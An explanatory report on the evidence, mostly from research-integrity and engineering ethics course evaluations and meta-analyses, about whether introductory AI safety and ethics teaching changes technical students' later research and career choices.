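# The Effect of Introductory Safety and Ethics Courses on Technical Students' Later Research Choices

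## The steps between a course and a research choice

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Universities and charities teach the subject to students of computer science, mathematics and engineering, partly in the hope that some of them will later work on it. The practical question is whether teaching students about AI safety once leads any of them to make different research choices some years later. A research choice is a decision about which topic or project to work on, or which funder, laboratory or employer to work for. AI safety courses are too new to provide much evidence, so most of it comes from older courses in engineering ethics, computing ethics and research integrity.

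Introductory safety teaching is a first course, module or reading group on the harms a technology can do and how to prevent them, for people training to build it. It may be a single guest lecture or an embedded module, which places one or a few ethics sessions inside an ordinary technical course. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes Harvard's version, in which a philosopher and a computer scientist together plan one or two class sessions and an assignment for a course such as machine learning. Semester courses are much longer. Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course at Harvard, has 13 lectures, and the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* takes 60 hours of class and 120 of private study. Outside universities, the usual form is the reading group. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course from a philanthropic organisation, takes 30 hours over six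 days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator.

### Five steps

For such teaching to change someone's work, five things normally have to happen.

1. **Learning.** The student understands something new, such as how developers test a model for dangerous behaviour.
2. **Attitude.** The student comes to think the problem matters more than it seemed to before.
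3. **Persistence.** The student still thinks so years later, after other courses and a first job.
4. **Conduct.** The student acts on it, for instance by running a safety test that no manager required. Conduct means what people do, as opposed to what they say they would do.
5. **Choice of work.** The student picks a topic, a laboratory or an employer partly for this reason.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 students learn something from the course, 40 of those come to care about it, 20 still care five years later, 10 ever act on it, and 2 take a different job. A funder who wanted new researchers would get only two, even though an evaluator who tested the class in the last week would report that the course worked for 80% of students.

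Psychologists have measured how closely such steps are related in workplace training. They mostly use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959, which separates trainees' reactions, their learning, their behaviour on the job and the results for the organisation. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, pooled 34 studies that had measured more than one of these in the same people. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relation. Trainees' reactions of all kinds correlated at 0.08 with what they had learned by the end of the course, and liking the course correlated at 0.02 with that learning. Learning correlated at 0.11 with later job performance, which means that differences in learning accounted for about 1% of the differences in performance.

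A correlation shows whether the people who did best on one measure also did best on the next, so a course that taught everybody equally well could produce a correlation of zero. Some of the weakness in these correlations also comes from mismatched measures, such as a narrow test compared with a broad rating of performance. Where both measures stayed close to the content of the training, the average correlation was 0.16, against 0.04 where only one did. Even 0.16 is far too low to predict later behaviour from a test or questionnaire. If organisers can ask only one question at the last session, they should probably ask whether participants expect to use what they learned. Such judgements correlated at 0.18 with later performance, though that figure comes from only three studies.

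A participant can also skip steps. BlueDot looks for promising people during its courses, introduces them to hiring managers and gives small grants. Someone who already cared about AI safety and learned little might still change jobs through one of those introductions, even if an attitude survey found no change. Better survey results would not show that anyone had changed jobs either, so studies of career effects need to measure careers directly.

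### Effect size

Most studies of teaching report an effect size: the difference a course makes, in standard deviations of the outcome. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers write the effect size as *d*, or as *g* when they add a correction for small samples:

*d* = (average of the taught group − average of the untaught group) ÷ standard deviation

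Suppose students who took a course average 65 out of 100 on a safety test, similar students who did not take it average 60, and the standard deviation is 20. The effect size is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student who took the course would score higher than about 60% of those who did not, instead of 50%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s that researchers call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Daniël Lakens calls these values arbitrary in his primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. Kraft (2020) argues in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* that they have misled people about education. Cohen drew them from a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, whereas the average effect in 141 large randomised trials of education programmes in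 the United States and Britain was only 0.06.

Standardized effect sizes are also awkward for careers, because entering a field is a yes-or-no outcome and usually a rare one. If 2% of untaught students enter a field, the standard deviation of that outcome is 0.14. A course that doubled that share to 4% would have an effect size of 0.02 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.14, which is below the 0.2 that Cohen called "small". A department hoping to produce researchers would still consider doubling their number a great success, so plain percentages are a better way to report career outcomes.

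Effect sizes are useful for comparing steps. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, found 17 sets of results in which researchers had measured both learning and behaviour at work in the same trainees. The average effect was 0.66 on learning and 0.44 on behaviour. Across their whole collection the two averages were almost equal (0.63 and 0.62), but those figures come largely from different programmes, so the comparison within studies is more informative, even though it covers only 839 trainees. Kraft gives similar cases from schools. Coaching raised the quality of teachers' practice by 0.47 standard deviations and their pupils' achievement by 0.18. Sought-after charter high schools in Boston had large effects on pupils' achievement while they were enrolled, moderate effects on whether they went to college, and limited effects on whether they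 finished. Entering a research field, like finishing college, takes years of separate decisions.

### Surveys, comparison groups and random assignment

The simplest way to evaluate a course is to hand out a questionnaire at the end. *Which course?* (2026) describes one from a language-technology course at the University of Texas at Austin. Of 26 students, 19 answered, and 75% of them said the course had made them want to explore new career paths or fields. The course had nothing to do with safety, which shows that a popular course in a fast-moving subject can draw this answer whatever its topic. Nobody recorded how many of the students already wanted to explore new paths. If the seven who did not reply had all said no, the share would fall to about 55%. In a similar evaluation of Harvard's embedded modules, over 80% of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. That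 is a good reason to keep running the modules, but it is evidence only of students' reactions. Grosz and her colleagues write that no single course with a module will produce ethically minded designers, and they expect the effect to build up over many courses.

A before-and-after survey is better. The evaluator asks the same questions at the start and end of the course and compares the answers. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports a survey designed to measure changes in understanding and career intentions among 205 school pupils who took five lessons on AI, including one on safety and data privacy. However, answers can change for reasons other than the course's content. Between the surveys, students take other courses, read the news and get used to the questions. They may also give the answers they think their teacher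 wants.

Researchers can deal with much of this by using a comparison group of similar people who did not take the course and measuring their outcomes in the same way. Suppose the taught students' scores rise from 50 to 58 while the comparison group's rise from 50 to 55. The course accounts for 3 of the 8 points, since the students would have gained the other 5 without it. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, a review for the US National Academies, Mumford (2017) describes this combination of before-and-after measurement and untrained controls as the preferred design, and suggests about 25 people per group for a stable estimate. That may be enough for test scores, but it is far too few for career outcomes. If 2% of students enter a field, a group of 25 will contain an average of only 0.5 students who do.

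Random assignment is the surest way to make the two groups similar. A charity with 200 good applicants for 100 places can draw lots to decide who gets in. With enough people, the two groups then start out alike in motivation, talent and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. *Randomized Trials*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, treats random assignment as the benchmark for judging every other method. Researchers can also follow randomly assigned groups for decades. In 1962 the Perry preschool project in Michigan randomly assigned 123 children to receive or not receive intensive early education, and researchers were still collecting data on them at age 27. The results can still be biased if participants drop out of contact, especially if those who changed careers are the most eager to reply. Organisers who refuse to draw lots can use other methods, such as comparing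 applicants just above and just below the line for admission (regression discontinuity).

### Students who would have gone anyway

Without random assignment, the main danger is self-selection, the tendency of people already inclined towards an outcome to choose the course. Angrist and Pischke illustrate this with hospitals in *The Experimental Ideal*. In a large American health survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for everyone else. It is more likely that ill people go to hospital than that hospitals make people ill.

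The same reasoning applies to a course. In words:

observed gap between takers and non-takers = effect of the course on the takers + gap that would have existed without the course

To put this in symbols, let D be 1 for a student who takes the course and 0 for one who does not. Let Y be 1 if the student later enters the field and 0 otherwise. Each student has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the course and Y₀ without it, but only one of them ever happens. E[Y | D = 1] is the average of Y among takers, which is simply the share of them who enter. Then:

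E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

The left side equals E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0], because takers had the course and the others did not. Subtracting E[Y₀ | D = 1] and adding it back gives the right side. The bracketed term is selection bias, and the first term on the right is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to the takers and what would have happened to them without the course.

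In an invented department of 1,000 students, 100 choose an AI safety course. Some students were already interested in the field, and one in five of them will enter it whether or not they take the course. Nobody else will enter it. Interested students make up 60 of the 100 who take the course but only 180 of the 900 who don't. So 12 of the takers (12%) enter the field, as do 36 of the others (4%). The course appears to triple the rate of entry but has no effect on it. In the formula, 12 − 4 = 0 + (12 − 4).

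The same observed figures would fit quite different courses:

| Invented case | Takers who enter | Takers who would have entered without the course | Non-takers who enter | Effect on takers (points) | Gap without the course (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0 | 8 |
| Useful course | 12% | 9% | 4% | +3 | 5 |
| Off-putting course | 12% | 14% | 4% | −2 | 10 |

These cases differ only in the third column, which no survey of graduates can fill in directly. BlueDot's figures belong in the second column. It reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on "making AI go well".

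Selection can also make a course look worse than it is, as when a university sends students to an integrity course because they broke a rule. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording students' characteristics before the course, and Mumford lists interest in ethics, intentions and earlier ethics teaching among those to record. This helps only with differences that the questions measure. Two students may both tick "very interested" when one of them has already applied for a job in the field.

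### How far ethics courses can stand in

Engineering ethics and research integrity are the subjects most similar to introductory safety and ethics courses that have a long record of evaluation. Evaluations in Mumford's review go back to 1987. Research-integrity courses, called "responsible conduct of research" (RCR) in the United States, teach honest and responsible research practice. Courses in both subjects teach the same kind of students at about the same stage, are often short, and cover harm and responsibility, to which most technical degrees otherwise give little attention.

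Research-integrity courses mostly concern conduct within a job the student has already chosen, such as how to handle data, whom to credit as an author, and when to declare a conflict of interest. AI safety courses often also try to influence which job the student chooses. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Barak, who also works at OpenAI, writes that he would count it a great success if his graduates worked in AI safety in any capacity, including at OpenAI's competitors. But there are exceptions among both kinds of course. Tübingen's stated objectives mention only understanding and practical skills, and Harvard's embedded modules encourage students to ask which technologies they should build at all, a question that bears directly on their choice of projects.

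This difference changes what counts as success. A research-integrity course should improve the conduct of nearly everyone who takes it, so an average score is a sensible test. A course meant to bring researchers into a small field can succeed by leading two students in a hundred to join it, which may barely change the class average.

Evaluators can observe a former student's job far more easily than a breach of research ethics. Mumford explains that they rarely measure real breaches, because breaches are infrequent and watching for them raises ethical problems. Instead, they give students written scenarios and ask them to choose a response. An AI safety charity that waits five years can look up where its former students work, and where the applicants it rejected work.

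Courses also differ in who attends. The University of Oklahoma gives its research-integrity programme to every student on a research or teaching stipend, about 600 a year, so its classes include people who would never have volunteered. Most AI safety reading groups consist of volunteers. Kraft notes that programmes aimed at the people most likely to benefit tend to show larger effects, which suggests that results from compulsory ethics classes could understate what a voluntary course achieves. But volunteers may already have made up their minds, leaving the course little to change. It is unclear which matters more.

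Finally, a researcher can usually decide to handle data honestly without anyone's permission, but working in AI safety requires an employer, supervisor or funder to agree. A student may learn the material, care about it for years and apply for every opening, and still end up doing something else. Ethics courses are therefore a fair guide to whether students will learn the material and keep caring about it, but a much weaker guide to where they will work.

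## What research-integrity courses change by the last session

Research-integrity courses have been evaluated for decades, largely because American funders required them. In 1989 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, told universities to teach responsible research to every graduate student and postdoctoral fellow on its National Research Service Awards. According to the National Academies' *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), that order led many institutions to start their courses. In the early 1990s the requirement spread to researchers who received grants, and the National Science Foundation later adopted its own. *America COMPETES at 5 years*, an analysis of the training plans that research universities wrote for the foundation, found that 78 institutions (86%) planned to teach the subject only once.

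### Three meta-analyses

Three teams have pooled the evaluations in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into a weighted average. The psychologist Alison Antes and her colleagues published one in 2009 that covered 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences, with 3,041 participants, most of them doctoral students. Mumford, a member of the team, gives the average effect size as 0.42 and calls it weak but beneficial. Most of the evaluators tested moral reasoning, many of them with the Defining Issues Test, which presents several moral dilemmas and scores how consistently people put ethical principles ahead of self-interest or convention.

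Logan Watts and colleagues followed in 2017 with a much larger collection of 66 studies, 150 effect sizes and 10,069 participants. The average effect varied with what the evaluators had tested, from 0.78 on knowledge to 0.39 on moral reasoning and 0.25 on moral judgement.

The third team, Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2021), set stricter rules in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*. They screened 1,548 records and kept 30 studies, with 75 effect sizes. Each study had to compare participants' test results with their own earlier results or with those of an untaught group, so studies that relied only on students' own reports of how much they had learned did not qualify. The team also excluded courses in general professional ethics, such as those for nurses, and courses that dealt only with plagiarism. Only 13 of the 66 studies in the Watts collection met these rules. The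 average effect across all outcomes was 0.52, a little above the 2009 figure.

### Knowledge, judgement, attitude and behaviour

Katsarov and his colleagues argue against relying on an overall average like this, because a course can improve one ability and leave another unchanged. Earlier research had found only low correlations between a person's different ethical abilities. The team therefore sorted the results into five kinds of outcome. The confidence interval in the table is the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well.

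| Outcome | What the tests measured | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalling and understanding concepts, facts and procedures | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Judgement | Making ethical decisions and justifying them with sound reasons | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 | 803 |
| Sensitivity | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical problem | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 | 407 |
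| Attitude | Endorsing the norms of responsible research | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 | 184 |
| Behaviour | Actual or planned conduct, moral courage and self-efficacy | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 | 121 |

The result for knowledge is the most secure and the least surprising. One test included a multiple-choice question on which item in a list does not count as a contribution to a scientific paper. A student who has just heard a session on authorship should be able to answer that. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 would put the average student who took the course above about 74% of students who did not.

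Judgement is harder to teach, and the figure of 0.41 is probably too high, because researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished. The results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average. If too few fall below it, an analyst can estimate how many studies are missing, add them and recalculate the average. Katsarov and colleagues did this and estimated that three judgement results were missing. Adding them lowered the average to 0.33, which would put the average taught student above about 63% of untaught students instead of 66%. They found no sign of missing studies for the other four outcomes.

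Some researchers also leave results out of papers they do publish. Researchers in one of the 30 studies used two tests of judgement but gave no figures for the Defining Issues Test because it had shown no significant effect. The meta-analysis could therefore count only the test with the more favourable result. None of the included studies found a significant improvement on the Defining Issues Test, even where students made large gains on other measures. Students seem to get better at reasoning about the research problems they practised in class, while their general moral reasoning stays about the same.

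The evidence on attitudes is much thinner, with six effect sizes and 184 people. The true average effect could plausibly be anywhere from slight to large. These studies also measured whether students endorsed the norms of responsible research, which most students presumably endorse already. An AI safety course usually tries instead to change how much students think a problem matters compared with everything else they could work on. Crean, Gordijn and Kearns (2024) noticed a similar gap when they reviewed 86 publications in *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching*. Claims that the teaching had raised awareness of ethical issues appeared in 36 publications, but claims that it had raised motivation appeared in only six, two of which offered no evidence. Some of the other publications relied on earlier reviews, so even these counts exaggerate the number of independent findings.

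The largest average in the table, 0.69 for behaviour, is not evidence that the courses changed anyone's conduct. Katsarov and his colleagues included planned behaviour, moral courage and self-efficacy (confidence in being able to act) in this category because these measures reflect people's readiness to follow their own judgement. A student who leaves the course more confident that she would report a colleague for faking data gets a higher "behaviour" score, whether or not she ever reports anyone. Another measure in the category was how carelessly participants filled in a questionnaire. The five results come from 121 people in total, or about 24 per result.

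People's descriptions of themselves may not match their behaviour. Crean and colleagues describe a survey in which 93% of participants considered themselves honest and trustworthy, yet 73% of the same participants admitted that they had recently lied or cheated. Most of the behaviour studies in their review relied on some form of self-report. Crean and colleagues conclude that research-integrity teaching can improve awareness and reasoning, but that motivation and action are harder to change because they also depend on research culture and other factors outside a course's control.

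### Course length and compulsory attendance

In the Watts meta-analysis, courses of less than 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for those of 16 hours or more. Antes and her colleagues had found the opposite in 2009, when the most effective programmes ran for more than 9 hours.

Katsarov and his colleagues suspected that the Watts result came from pooling easy outcomes with hard ones. Evaluators of short courses often test recall, while evaluators of long courses more often test judgement, which takes much longer to develop. In an invented example, course length makes no difference, and every course improves recall by 0.8 and judgement by 0.3. If ten evaluations of short courses include seven tests of recall and three of judgement, their average is (7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 10, or 0.65. If ten evaluations of long courses include two tests of recall and eight of judgement,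 their average is (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.3) ÷ 10, or 0.40. The short courses appear far better even though students learn just as much from the long ones.

This would also explain why the 2009 result went the other way, since the evaluations in that collection mostly tested decision-making and moral reasoning. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Katsarov and his colleagues predicted that longer courses would do better on each outcome taken separately, and the prediction failed. For knowledge and for judgement, length made no significant difference after they adjusted for other features of the courses. The unadjusted averages for judgement even favoured short courses, at 0.85 for those under 5 hours and 0.20 for those over 20 hours, though the first figure rests on only three results. Length mattered only when they combined all five outcomes and adjusted for the kind of outcome and several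 other differences. Courses of more than 5 hours then scored 0.3 to 0.4 higher than shorter ones, but courses of over 20 hours did no better than those of 5 to 10.

Some evidence supports teaching for more than a single afternoon, but very little suggests that a full semester produces higher scores on the last day than a 10-hour course. A longer course does cover more material, and a narrow test will miss most of it. Katsarov and his colleagues similarly warn that when short interventions show large effects, as the digital research-ethics game *Academical* did, the tests may have covered too little for the gains to be evidence of wider learning.

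They also compared compulsory courses with voluntary ones. Participants in compulsory courses gained about 0.3 standard deviations less knowledge than those in voluntary courses run outside the curriculum, and Katsarov and his colleagues suggest that volunteers were more motivated. Results from compulsory ethics classes therefore probably understate how much volunteers would learn. There was no such difference for judgement. For attitude, sensitivity and behaviour together, the unadjusted averages favoured compulsory courses, at 0.59 against 0.39 for voluntary courses within the curriculum. Perhaps people who volunteer for an ethics course already hold most of the attitudes it teaches. If the same is true of AI safety reading groups, their members will probably learn a lot without changing their minds much.

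### Studies without a comparison group

Many of the studies behind these averages compared students only with their own earlier scores. This can make a course look more effective than it is, particularly at improving knowledge, because students also learn rules about authorship and data from their supervisors.

Katsarov and his colleagues looked for this and other distortions by scoring each study on seven aspects of quality, including its design, its response rate and the reliability of its tests. Design made no significant difference when they compared studies on one aspect at a time, but when they considered several aspects together, studies without a control group seemed to overstate effects, mainly on knowledge. Low response rates had a clearer influence. Across all outcomes combined, studies that had data from at least half of their participants found effects 0.26 to 0.29 smaller than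 the rest. When students stop attending or don't care enough to take the final test, the evaluator is left with data from the students who learned most.

Other flaws made the courses' effects look smaller. Studies that corrected for social desirability, the habit of giving answers that make one look good, tended to find larger effects than those that did not, possibly because students who give the most virtuous answer before the course cannot raise their scores. Mistakes in data analysis also seem to have hidden some gains in knowledge.

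The reviewers disagree about how much the design of a study matters. Mumford reports that in the 2009 collection, studies with stronger designs typically found larger effects, the opposite of what we would expect if missing comparison groups had inflated the results. However, he mentions stronger designs and stronger teaching together, and well-funded teams may have had both. A meta-analysis cannot easily separate the two. Randomised trials could, but reviewers have not insisted on them. For example, *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 evaluations of ethics courses for medical students and doctors, and accepted any with either before-and-after measurements or an untaught control group.

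Many of the tests are also of unknown quality. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two researchers who had reviewed the evidence said that many studies used unvalidated scoring systems, especially for attitudes and knowledge, meaning that nobody had checked whether they measured what they were meant to measure. Some studies described a course only by the number and length of its sessions, so another university could not have copied it even if it had worked. Eight years later, Crean and colleagues found unvalidated surveys in 31 publications and validated tests in 12. They add that even a validated test can be wrong for a particular course. The Defining Issues Test, for example, is a poor way to assess a course that mainly teaches rules.

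### Existing courses

The courses in the meta-analyses may also be better than the average course. Mumford noted that many of the courses in the 2009 meta-analysis had outside funding, and he doubted whether routine teaching would do as well. In *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*, Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) tested courses that universities were already running. Between 2005 and 2007 they contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed the test.

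Mumford and his colleagues had designed the test for students in particular fields. Each student reads a story set in a laboratory or research group like their own. Three or four events follow, and for each the student chooses two responses from a list of 8 to 12, some more ethical than others. The events concern handling data, running studies, professional relations and the business side of research. Students took one version before the course and another after it.

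Overall, the students' decisions did not become more ethical. Mumford gives the effect size as −0.08, which is practically zero. Decisions about business matters, such as bidding for contracts, became less ethical. The researchers also scored how students approached each problem. After the course, students were more aware of the circumstances and thought more about their own motives, but they were less inclined to seek help or consider other people's point of view. They were also more likely to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

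Antes and colleagues suggest several ways a course might do this. It might teach students that the main thing is to stay out of ethical trouble, make them overconfident about handling it, or persuade them that they are ethical people and so whatever they decide must be acceptable. If overconfidence is the problem, the self-efficacy counted as a success in the "behaviour" category above could sometimes be a bad sign. A safety course could go wrong similarly if its graduates believed that, having studied the risks, they no longer needed anyone else to check their work.

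The study does not prove that the courses did harm. It had no comparison group, so the declines could have had other causes, such as boredom with retaking a long test. Boredom alone would probably have lowered every score, though, and some rose. The researchers also examined many outcomes, and a few are likely to rise or fall by chance. However, only one in five of the instructors they approached took part, and these were probably the more committed ones, which makes the lack of any overall improvement more worrying.

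Better results are possible on the same kind of test. Mumford and his colleagues used the findings of the 2009 meta-analysis to design a two-day programme for University of Oklahoma students on stipends. Senior doctoral students teach it in ten blocks, through cases and role plays. Participants practise specific strategies, such as predicting the consequences of a decision and considering everyone it affects. Their decisions improved by an average of 0.91, with a range of 0.49 to 1.82 across the four areas of research practice. These results held for five years while the instructors changed, so ordinary, repeated teaching can be effective.

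The Oklahoma group designed both the course and the test. Its students should do well because the course drills them in considering other people's interests, which the test rewards. A result from another university, described in an account published by the National Academies, makes this less of a concern. The organisers of a course for graduate students in health science gave the Oklahoma group's test before and after the course. Overall decision-making improved significantly, as did scores on business practices, data management and professional practices, but scores on how to run a study did not.

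These results are hard to reduce to one number, because a carefully designed course can produce large gains on a demanding test, while 40 existing courses together produced none. For the same reason, a successful pilot of an AI safety course at one university is weak evidence about what would happen if fifty others adopted it with less money and less enthusiastic teachers. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* reports the research-ethics educator Michael Kalichman's view that we don't know whether research-integrity education works, partly because the courses have such different aims. That view is reasonable for attitudes and behaviour but too pessimistic about knowledge, where the gains are consistent enough to survive most of the objections above.

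Hardly any of these evaluations covered research choices. One exception, *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (2025), evaluated a course on corporate influence over science, with about 16 participants and no comparison group. Their median score on a knowledge test rose from 2 to 4. Their median rating of how likely they were to accept corporate funding for their own research fell from 3 before the course to 2 just after it. It returned to 3 at a later follow-up, although the answers as a whole still differed from those at the start. Choosing a funder is a research choice, so this study comes closer than the others to measuring what AI safety courses are meant to influence, but participants only predicted what they would do if a company offered them money.

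## What engineering and computing ethics courses change during a degree

Engineering and computing students usually meet ethics as undergraduates, several years before they choose a research topic or an employer. ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, expects every programme to develop students' ethical and professional responsibility, but the emphasis varies between programmes. Hess and Fore (2018) observed in a review that many programmes have no explicit focus on ethical development, as cited in *Influences on U.S. undergraduate engineering students’ perceptions of ethics and social responsibility* (Howland, Claussen and colleagues, 2022).

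Hess and Fore also found little evidence about the courses that did exist. In selected journals from 2000 to 2015, they found only 26 articles that described a course and explained how its teachers had evaluated it. Most of the teachers used professional codes, case studies and discussion, but their goals and tests varied so much that Hess and Fore declined to name any best practice. The literature has grown since then. A later review gathered 159 studies of teaching and testing published between 2013 and 2022, and sorted them by whether the aim was moral awareness, ethical and professional knowledge, or moral reasoning. The reviewers adapted these categories from the work of the psychologist James Rest, whose own model also includes moral motivation, the weight a person gives to doing right compared with other goals. The review has no category for motivation, although motivation probably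 matters more than the other three for choosing a job.

### What the tests measure

Rest also devised the best-known test in the field, the Defining Issues Test. The current version, the DIT-2, has five stories and takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. In one story, a doctor must decide whether to give an overdose of painkiller to a frail patient who is suffering. The student reads 12 considerations that might bear on the decision, rates the importance of each, and ranks the top four. The student's own view of what the doctor should do does not affect the main score.

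The considerations reflect three ways of thinking. The Online Ethics Center's *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)* describes these as focusing on personal interest, on maintaining norms, or on "post-conventional" principles for judging the norms themselves. *Measures of Ethical Development*, from the center that runs the test, explains that people rank highly the items that make sense to them and fit their preferred way of thinking.

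The traditional score, the P index, is the share of ranking points that go to post-conventional items. A student's first choice in each story earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, so five stories provide 50 points. If 20 of them go to post-conventional items, the student's score is 40%. A newer index, N2, also accounts for how clearly the student rates those items above the ones about personal interest.

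Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, compared the P index with possible replacements, partly on whether each picked up the effects of teaching. The DIT can detect such effects, but when a course produces no gain, it may be the wrong test for that course. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, distinguish the morality of institutions, rules and roles from that of everyday dealings between people, and say that Kohlbergian theories are most useful for the former. A student could learn how to challenge a colleague's misleading safety report without scoring any higher on the DIT.

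Situational-judgement questions are closer to the job. Howland and her colleagues used eight multiple-choice items with right and wrong answers. Five resembled questions on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which American engineers take to become licensed, and three asked how the student would respond to a typical ethical dilemma. Items like these can show whether students know what their profession expects of them, but not whether they would do it when a deadline was near and a manager disagreed. They can also be too easy. First-semester students in the study already averaged between 5 and 6 correct answers out of 8, which left little room for a course to improve their scores.

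The third approach is to ask students about themselves. The University of Toronto, which adds ethics modules to computer science courses, measures ethical awareness and self-efficacy with a custom scale, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. This approach takes only a few minutes and suits an evaluator who wants to know whether students have become more interested or confident.

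Even carefully collected self-reports can be hard to interpret. Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, surveyed 65 former students of an elective ethics course at Virginia Tech and 68 people from the same graduate programme who had not taken it. Of those who had taken the course, 35% said they had knowingly behaved unethically at least once, compared with 13% of the others. Mazzola and colleagues think the course may have taught people to recognise and admit minor wrongs that others overlook, but they cannot rule out that hearing about so much misconduct made it seem normal.

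Confidence is just as hard to interpret. In an earlier study that Mazzola and colleagues cite, students who had taken a week-long ethics module felt less prepared for ethical challenges than students who had not. They may have learned how much they did not know, so their lower confidence does not necessarily mean that the module failed.

None of these tests measures whether students see ethical responsibility as part of who they are. In *Development and Validation of Engineering Professional Moral Identity Measure*, Kim and McOwen (2026) argue that engineering ethics teaching often emphasises reasoning and overlooks this sense of identity. They developed an eight-item scale to measure it, using data from 515 practising engineers. A scale like theirs might predict career choices better than the DIT does, but someone would have to test that.

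Even when a student does well on a classroom test, teachers also cannot tell whether the student will use the material after graduation. *Instructional Assessment in the Classroom*, a chapter published by the National Academies, points out that this is as true of first-year chemistry as of ethics. The comparison is a fair defence of ethics teachers, who should not be held to a higher standard than chemistry teachers, but it is less helpful to a charity that pays for a course because it expects graduates to use what they learned.

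### Conflicting results on moral reasoning

Engineering courses have produced contradictory results on the DIT. Howland and colleagues summarise the main studies. Self and Ellison (1998) tested two cohorts of students and found that moral reasoning improved significantly after a course on ethical and social issues in engineering. Loui (2006) found that scores rose after students watched a video case study and discussed it in class.

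*Engineering Ethical Curricula* (Drake, Griffin and colleagues, 2005) compared a full-semester ethics course at the Georgia Institute of Technology with an engineering course that contained an ethics module. The researchers picked these formats because departments have to choose between them. Engineering degrees have little room for another course, and a module is easier to fit to the students' discipline, but a few sessions may be too little to develop their judgement. Students in both classes took the DIT-2 before and after the teaching, as did a control class with no ethics instruction.

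The journal version, *Engineering ethical curricula* (2005), reports that the module did not improve moral reasoning. Students in the full course did better than those in the module, but Howland and colleagues count the study as showing no improvement from either.

This study deserves more weight than a simple before-and-after comparison because it had a control class. *Moral reasoning development norms for Defining Issue Test 2*, which uses results from 73,740 people, found that DIT scores generally, though not consistently, rise from one level of education to the next. Students might therefore have made some of the gain seen after a semester-long course without taking it. A video and a discussion are too short for that to explain a gain. Practice with the test is a likelier problem there, though a good discussion may also really improve students' answers for a while.

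However, Drake and his colleagues compared whole classes, and one class may have had a better teacher or more tired students. Their result is evidence against a large, dependable effect on moral reasoning, but it does not prove that the effect is zero. They recommend integrating ethics teaching into the curriculum at several points and tying it to the discipline. This advice is sensible, but they had not tested repeated teaching, and the module that failed was already discipline-specific.

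### Four years at four universities

Howland and her colleagues followed students for almost an entire degree. In autumn 2015 they surveyed 757 first-semester engineering and technology students at Arizona State University, Brigham Young University, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue University. They surveyed them again in autumn 2017 and spring 2019. The results come from only the 226 students who answered all three surveys.

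The surveys contained five established measures, with 71 questions in all:

- **Situational judgement:** the eight multiple-choice items described above.
- **Ethical climate:** how ethical students thought their university was.
- **Justice beliefs:** whether they expected fair outcomes for themselves and, separately, for other people.
- **Political and social involvement:** how many of 12 issues, such as improving understanding between races, they rated as very important or essential.
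- **Moral disengagement:** how far they accepted acting in ways that ignore moral considerations.

The researchers also asked about 17 experiences that might affect these scores, including internships, regular volunteering, undergraduate research, study abroad and formal ethics instruction. For 15 of these, the researchers compared how much participants and non-participants had changed between the first survey and the last. They left out student government and a scholars' programme because too few students had taken part.

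They found almost no difference. The 94 students who reported formal ethics instruction changed no differently from the 127 who did not, on any of the measures. Only three experiences went with a different pattern of change:

| Experience | Measure | Participants, 2015 to 2019 | Non-participants, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours programme | Situational judgement (out of 8) | 6.2 to 6.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 |
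| Fraternity or sorority | Situational judgement (out of 8) | 5.6 to 5.4 | 5.6 to 6.1 |
| Fraternity or sorority | Expecting justice for oneself | 22.7 to 20.3 | 21.2 to 20.6 |
| Service-learning course | Moral disengagement (lower is better) | 48.3 to 45.6 | 48.4 to 49.5 |

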